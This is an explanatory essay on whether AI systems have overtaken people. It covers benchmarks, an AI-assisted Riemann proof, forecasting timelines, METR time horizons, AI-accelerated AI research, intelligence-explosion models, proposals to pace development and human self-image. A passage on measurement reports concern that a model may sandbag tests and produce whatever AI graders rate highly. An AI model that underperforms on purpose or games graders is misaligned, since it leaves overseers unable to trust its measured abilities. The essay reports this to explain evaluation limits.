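Robots are also improving. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, about double the previous best of 20 per cent, and was also faster. Mowshowitz concludes that general methods and more computing power are bringing rapid progress in robotics, as they did in other fields.

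The doubling is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how machines compare with people, because Mowshowitz gives no human score. A single benchmark also covers only a small part of the range of physical tasks. An ordinary adult can clear up after dinner in a stranger's kitchen, or help carry a sofa down a narrow staircase, without special training. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers through city traffic, but driving is one skill that a company can practise over millions of miles in much the same vehicle. People almost certainly still lead in physical work in general.

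### Three yardsticks, three answers

| Field | Test | People | Best AI result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis | No accepted proof since 1859 | Proved, with one mathematician | Nov 2026 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Probably no one person could solve most of it | 98% | Sept 2026 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 100% | 81.2% | late 2026 |
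| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 100% | 100% | Nov 2026 |
| Paid work | Remote Labor Index | The professional's own work | Equal or better in 41.3% of projects | Nov 2026 |
| Research judgement | TASTE | 77% (estimate) | 60% | Aug 2026 |
| Physical work | Ember-0 | No score for comparison | 41% | Nov 2026 |

Machines have overtaken the average person at most thinking that can be done at a desk. An ordinary adult could not begin most FrontierMath problems, and the typical person now needs more moves than the best model on ARC-AGI-3's games. A machine's score of 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index is probably higher than an average person's would be, since few people could produce an architect's drawings or an animator's film. The average person is still better at physical work and at learning steadily from experience, where agents did poorly on 2026 benchmarks.

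How the best AI systems compare with the best experts depends on the field. They are ahead of any individual at finding proofs for at least some problems, since the world's leading number theorists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without success. They are behind good professionals on most freelance projects and behind experts at judging safety research, so they must be further behind the best people in those fields.

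Machines have not overtaken collective human ability, but the case is less clear in mathematics. One mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which a collective of mathematicians connected by journals and universities had failed to prove over 167 years. But Claude had learned from what those mathematicians wrote, and the proof depends on a language and a library of definitions that other people built. People may also have proved it without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and that they are still working through it. Outside mathematics, no AI system has come close to doing what a large scientific institution or a manufacturing industry does.

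### Would people notice?

Whitesides doubts that people would notice a self-aware network. Similarly, examiners may find it hard to recognise a system that is more capable than they are.

Part of the difficulty is that tests run out of room at the top. Burnell and colleagues suggest scoring systems with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, a system of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

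$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose a test has 50 questions of equal difficulty. A system whose ability matches that difficulty gets 25 right on average, and one more unit of ability adds about 12. A system already four units above the difficulty gets 49, and another unit adds only about half a question. Two systems that both score 98 per cent could therefore differ greatly in ability.

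Examiners can write harder tests, and ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. But for most tests the examiner has to know the right answers, so the questions cannot go far beyond what people have already worked out.

Tests that rely on expert opinion are of little use for detecting a model with better judgement than the experts. If the experts' labels in a version of TASTE were right 80 per cent of the time, a flawless judge would score only 80 per cent, because it would lose a point wherever the experts were wrong, while someone who shared all their mistakes would score 100. This probably does not explain the low scores of current models. Experts seem to agree with one another well above chance, so they are likely responding to something real that the models miss.

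A system's score also depends on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing math problems, did so badly at simple games. Once the company turned on the two features used in the adapted setup, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

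Zeng and colleagues went further with software that has the model write down each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 per cent to 95.35 per cent without any change to the model itself. The gain is a little overstated, because they reran the games with poor scores at a higher level of effort and kept the better result. They also supplied the strategy, so some of the credit belongs to people. Even so, anyone who judged the model by its official score in July would have badly underestimated what it could do.

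Worse, a model may do less than its best on a test, so a low score can mislead. Mowshowitz lists this "sandbagging" among the things to worry about with GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a talent for producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A system with both habits could score below its true ability on one test and above it on another.

Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A Lean checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding the overall argument. McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs from a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October and checked that they were consistent, while admitting to not understanding any of them. Mathematicians now rely on such checks before they publish. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back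 one result on fluids in September because its Lean check had not finished.

Programs confirmed the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann proof within about a day, while human experts are still reading Masullo's, which is 900 pages long.

People still have to check that the computer has verified the right theorem. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* explains that Lean can guarantee that code meets its formal specification, but cannot check whether the specification captures what its author meant. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, makes the same point about the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the theorem's statement and definitions is manageable because they are usually tiny compared with the proof.

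Mathematicians do not yet understand the result. Days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, so they deny that Alpöge's code counts as one. They are right that mathematicians want understanding, but their definition does not change who established that the hypothesis is true. We would also expect a machine that had surpassed the people checking its work to produce proofs too long for anyone to read.

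People can also come to understand an AI's proof after it is produced. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of a certain region but doesn't place them all on one line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

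In mathematics, people did notice, but only after the fact. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Most fields have nothing like Lean. If an AI system gave better advice than any expert about which diseases to study first, no program could confirm it overnight, and people might have to follow the advice for years to find out.

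## How likely a general overtaking is, and when

Machines now outperform the average person at most desk work, but a general overtaking would require more. It could mean that machines match most people at most tasks of every kind, including physical work, that they match the best experts in every field, or that they exceed collective human ability. Decades could separate these events, and some forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting the dates of different ones.

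### What forecasters expect

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

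An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from the wording. Perhaps "task" makes people think of an exercise with a clear end, while "occupation" makes them think of a particular nurse or electrician.

The dates also changed from one survey to the next. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2060 as the date for every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) describes an older survey, cited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, whose respondents expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. All these researchers answered before reasoning models existed, so their dates are now mostly of historical interest.

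Forecasting platforms collect predictions from people who keep track of their own accuracy. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reported that predictors on Metaculus, which he co-founded, gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50 per cent chance within two to five. The ranges cover separate questions about "weak" and "full" AGI, with even odds by about 2027 for the weak definition and about 2030 for the full one.

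Among detailed forecasts from late 2026, the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

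Until recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

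Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. He disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, who give a higher chance to a similar event a year sooner, although Erdil's version also requires an explosion. His median date for full automation was 2040. This is the closest thing to a forecast of when AI will exceed collective human ability, because machines that could do every job could also staff the laboratories and factories.

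### How earlier forecasts fared

Early forecasters were mostly too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000.

Recently, forecasters have more often been too cautious. In January 2026, the best AI system could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, made a median forecast that month of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, a new model could complete tasks of about 12 hours at the same success rate, with ten months of the year left.

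Lifland and colleagues did worse at forecasting how much AI would speed up AI research. Less than three months before their November update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speedup that now seems to be happening.

These recent misses are a good reason to expect earlier dates for abilities that tests measure well, but a weaker reason for abilities such as research judgement, where progress has been slow or hard to see. The early optimists were right that machines would come to do much intellectual work, but they expected it decades too soon.

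### METR's time horizons

Cotra's forecast used METR's time horizon, which many other forecasters also extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks, it has to rely on estimates.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

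$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is 0 and the probability is one half.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 will complete about 86 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, but 14 per cent of those that take 96 hours. An employer who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time can give it tasks of up to about 2.4 hours. These times measure how long a person would take, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

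METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. In early March, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the collection contained few long tasks. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

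In the original trend from 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 7.4 doublings. An agent would reach that point in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, and in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven.

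The curve may not continue, and human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that nearly all those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates for the newest models also depend heavily on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered some of these estimates by up to 20 per cent.

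Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. Developers initially used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their computing power, the amount can grow only as fast as the total does.

A bigger problem is that most work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolation gave the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

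Some of that gap may come from the tasks people give agents. If more than a fifth of them are impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete, no agent can succeed 80 per cent of the time, however short the tasks. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, even a factor of 133 would be only about seven doublings, or a delay of a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If this slower growth continues, it is a much stronger argument against early dates than the size of the gap.

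Models also showed weak judgement on METR's new tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored and did not consider useful in any case, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

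### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI progress might speed up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. That acceleration could have come from people finding a better training method, so it doesn't establish that recursive self-improvement is under way. Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research.

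METR looked for this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over eleven weeks there, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure, an index combining scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

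METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

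Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably, but an estimate of exactly a twofold speedup deserves little confidence.

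If the factor is about right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training. Suppose software normally supplies 60 per cent of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes 0.4, so doubling total progress requires software's contribution to rise from 0.6 to 1.6, a factor of 2.7. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 7. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because researchers have used up the easier improvements faster.

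Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports are unreliable. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In July, METR (2026) used a less direct method. If staff had spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic model gives a total speed-up of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. This calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work and that the extra code is as good as the old. The estimate is also for an earlier date than Cotra's, so it does not directly contradict hers.

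OpenAI has similar evidence. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since counting began in January 2025, Fortune reported, though people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In "An Alien Mind", published in September, Pachocki wrote of a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that this speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects jumps in ability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

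As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki knows far more than outsiders about the company's results, but also has an interest in making its technology sound powerful. Still, Pachocki does not treat this future as good news, and argues that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI still aims its research at self-improvement because Pachocki believes it could not stay at the frontier otherwise. Other companies can reason the same way, so they may all go faster than any of them thinks wise.

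### When the feedback accelerates

Faster research is not enough to produce Good's intelligence explosion. Each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and that each doubling of the total research ever done yields $r$ doublings of software capability, meaning the amount of AI research the same chips can do. After capability doubles, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did, so the time it needs changes by a factor of

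$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

This is less than 1 if $r$ is above 1, and more than 1 if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

| Doubling of capability | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
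| **All five** | **under 3 years** | **5 years** | **31 years** |

With $r = 2$, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so a limit outside the model would eventually have to stop the process. With $r = 0.5$, progress soon becomes very slow unless people add more chips or researchers. The slowdown is milder when $r$ is just below 1. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, but capability still rises 32-fold in a little over seven years, so machines could overtake people in that time without an intelligence explosion.

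Nobody has reliably measured $r$ for AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an explosion is unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom had found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The finding is right, but it does not imply that $r$ is below 1. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of research effort. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count, so $r$ was around 5 even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Software may behave differently, and better tools from other industries account for some of the gain. Still, the objection requires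 evidence that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to push $r$ below 1.

Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains, for example in chess ratings. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiplies a chess player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The scaling law for text prediction is better evidence for Thorstad's argument, because each further hundredfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less. That law, however, describes the effect of more computing power on one training method, whereas AI researchers would be looking for better methods.

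Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour increases total research effort by only 41 per cent, which cuts $r$ in half. A loop with $r = 1.6$ would then have $r = 0.8$ and slow down. If experiments are indispensable, they can slow the loop even more. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for a training run. AI that does that work ten times faster cuts the project from 10 weeks to 2.8. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of five unless researchers find ways to learn from shorter experiments.

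Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest version of this view, since progress has already roughly doubled without hitting such a limit. Davidson still finds it plausible that the limit will matter later, and adds that some methods may work only at scales that need bigger training runs. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

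Energy supply is a limit that takes longer to raise. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run at most about 1.4 million H100 chips, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are powered too. Better software can do more with the same electricity, but it cannot speed up the construction of power stations and their grid connections, which takes years. Robots might eventually speed it up, but machines are still weakest at physical work.

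Thorstad argues mainly against a sudden and enormous jump. His argument is compatible with machines gradually matching the best experts, as they have begun to do in mathematics. The feedback loop most affects when machines exceed collective human ability. Without it, they would have to acquire the skills of whole institutions one at a time, and dates like Erdil's 2040 look more reasonable than 2028.

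### Whether people will choose to build it

Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If machines have a 50 per cent chance of matching the best experts by some date without deliberate delay, and there is a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies delay them past it, the overall chance is 35 per cent. A forecast must therefore include the chance of deliberate delay, which people can change.

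Aguirre, a physicist, argues that people should not build systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and top human intelligence, because nobody could reliably control them. Under his proposal, governments would require developers to report how much computing power they use and would set hard caps on the amount used for training and operation. Companies that built the dangerous combination would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Instead of AGI, developers would build "Tool AI" that is very capable but stays under human control.

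A cap on computing power weakens as software improves. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, after five years a fixed cap would allow a system that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers of harmless products would object each time. The line between tools and agents is also hard to police, since someone can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to a harness. Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, but calls racing ahead at all costs absurd.

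Some AI developers want to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

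The waiting period would matter most in an explosion. In the $r = 2$ case, a 90-day wait after each doubling would lengthen the first five doublings from 34 months to about 46. More importantly, capability could double at most about four times a year, so it could no longer multiply many times over within weeks. Four doublings would still be a 16-fold increase each year, so the wait would give people time to examine each new system but do little to keep machines from overtaking them.

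Amodei opposes a general pause, while Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026), meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But this objection is about who benefits, and it could hold whether or not the risk is real. Rivalry between countries is harder to overcome, because a government that slows its own companies needs a way to know that others are doing the same.

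The public is more cautious than most governments. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until someone has proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for restraint, and the 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions. Still, in an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. These opinions will change the odds only if voters care enough to make governments act, and neither poll measured what people would give up to get what they want.

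## What losing first place would do to human self-understanding

Turing told his radio audience in 1951 that people would feel greatly humbled if machines overtook them. In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud had argued that science had already dealt three blows to human self-love: Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, and Freud himself argued that the conscious mind is not in charge of mental life. Several writers now add artificial intelligence as a fourth blow.

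### The argument from earlier displacements

In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argue that Copernicus took away humanity's central position in space, Darwin its place at the top of the living world, and Freud its belief that the conscious self rules the mind. AI, they argue, takes away its position as the most intelligent. The argument does not require machines to be conscious, because it concerns humanity's superiority at solving problems. Cambria and colleagues expect this loss to be more disruptive than the earlier ones, because people base much of their self-worth and authority on being intelligent. People also meet AI every day, whereas they had to study and reflect to absorb what Copernicus had done. Chen and colleagues ended their *Nature* article with a similar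 series, quoted by Daily Nous, that runs from Copernicus through Darwin to Turing and leaves out Freud.

Cambria and colleagues also say they avoid claims of broad "cognitive superiority" and credit AI only with strong performance at particular tasks. On that reading, humans still hold first place but can no longer be certain of keeping it.

The first blow in the series, Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe, may not have hurt human pride. *The great Copernican cliché* (Danielson, 2001) examines what people wrote about the centre before Copernicus and finds that most considered it a lowly place. In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter falls toward the centre, so the Earth sat where the coarsest material collected. Maimonides taught in the twelfth century that things become darker and more inert the nearer they are to the middle. Dante put hell inside the Earth and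 Satan at its exact midpoint, frozen in ice. A quarter of a century after Copernicus's book was published, Montaigne still wrote that humans lived in "the dirt and filth of the world".

For readers like these, moving the Earth up among the planets raised its status. In 1536 Nicholas Schönberg wrote to Copernicus encouraging him to publish, and described the new system as one in which the sun had the lowest, and therefore the central, place. Copernicus told the pope that God had made the universe for our sake.

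Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* agrees with Danielson, while Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, replied that it leaves out facts that support the popular story. Some people were upset at the time. John Donne complained in 1611 that the new philosophy "calls all in doubt", but he was mourning a lost order more than a lost rank, and Danielson's evidence about what the centre meant to educated people is strong. In a later chapter, *The Copernican Demotion of Humans*, Danielson (2009) added that the story flatters whoever tells it, because it humbles "Man" in general but presents modern, scientific people as enlightened enough to accept the demotion. Announcing a fourth blow flatters the person who announces it in the same way.

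This matters because Cambria and colleagues use the series to reassure readers. They say societies resisted each earlier revolution but eventually absorbed it into a more mature view of the world. If Copernicus demoted nobody, people had nothing to recover from in his case. Freud's demotion of humans depends on a theory of the mind that many psychologists reject, which leaves Darwin as the only clear precedent. Even in Darwin's case, the recovery has been slow. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37 per cent of American adults still said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years.

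Freud also treated disagreement with him as a symptom of wounded pride, and the new version partly does the same. Cambria and colleagues say that people who call AI a mere tool are in denial, and that people who fear it as a rival are projecting their own anxieties. This is surely true of some people, but one can also reach either view by looking at the evidence.

### Why a rival differs from a discovery

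Copernicus and Darwin described facts that had always been true. If machines overtake humans, the assumption that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth will have been true throughout recorded history until people made it false. Whitesides's example of the nuclear missile is therefore a closer precedent than Copernicus's discovery.

A discovery like Darwin's doesn't make anyone worse at their trade or easier to replace, whereas a machine peer could do people's work. People also had no say in whether the Earth moved, so the only sensible response to Copernicus was to accept that it did. They still have a say in whether to build a machine peer, so it is reasonable to respond with humility or to try to prevent it from being built.

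A third reaction is pride, since a machine as intelligent as humans would be among the largest products of collective human ability. But the few thousand people who built it will more easily feel that they made it than everyone else will, because most people's main contribution was writing something that ended up in the training text.

Darwin also left the assumption intact, since someone who accepted descent from apes could still say that humans were by far the cleverest animals. This became the usual consolation. In Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth traces the idea back much further, to a belief that mind and language bring us closer to God than to other animals. AI threatens the trait people had fallen back on, and psychologists have begun to test what they would fall back on next.

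### How people react to news about AI

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Santoro and Monin noticed that people tended to turn the conversation to what AI still could not do. In research published in 2023, they tested whether people change their idea of what it means to be human when a machine comes close to matching human abilities.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and they saw a small gap on the first ten and a large one on the rest. Then about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the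 remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

Further experiments tested two other explanations: that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted, and that any humanlike description of a non-human thing would have the same effect. The effect persisted, and mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

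Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that machines share. But participants who had read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as participants who had not, and they gave more weight to some other attributes.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a set of three experiments with 920 Chinese participants, reported a different result. The first experiment concerned agency, the capacity to think, plan and communicate. One group read that systems like ChatGPT have a great deal of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have very little, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated how essential agency is to humans on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.65 in the ChatGPT group, 5.20 in the robot group and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The ChatGPT and robot groups differ by 0.59 standard deviations,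 which means that a random member of the robot group would give a higher rating than a random member of the ChatGPT group about two times in three.

In the second experiment, reading about capable machines also made people feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7), and this feeling explained part of the drop. When the researchers manipulated the feeling directly in the third experiment, it accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

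These results are hard to interpret because the scale ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". A participant who has just learned that ChatGPT can plan may well move toward the robot end without considering planning any less essential for humans. The study's explanation for the conflict with Santoro and Monin is that they asked about abilities people have long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. That is plausible for those two abilities but less so for language and logic, which were on the same list.

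Other experiments fit poorly with the idea that AI wounds people's self-image. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, had people rate their own capacities to act and to feel before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated both capacities higher in themselves but considered them less uniquely human.

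In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who saw the video arguing that robots could be conscious rated them a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 versus 4.08), but not a greater threat to safety or jobs. They were also more comfortable with robots, which suggests that losing our special position was not what mattered most.

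Beliefs about human uniqueness affect how people judge a machine's work. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* found that people liked the same artwork less when its label credited AI, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for public health campaigns. People found the task less meaningful if they thought AI had written the slogans, even though the slogans were identical. Perhaps they were defending their species, or perhaps they simply prefer dealing with a person.

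All these studies record what people answer soon after reading or watching something. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. A survey lasting a few minutes cannot answer that question. The experience of people whose field a machine took over years ago is a better guide.

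### Go since AlphaGo

Go players have lived with a superior machine for longer than almost anyone else whose skill was thought to be deeply intuitive. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players ever, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, aged 36. ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI* quotes him as saying that he was not at the top even if he became number one "through frantic efforts". In 2024 he told The New York Times, in an interview carried by The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing". He now lectures about AI to give others more warning than he had.

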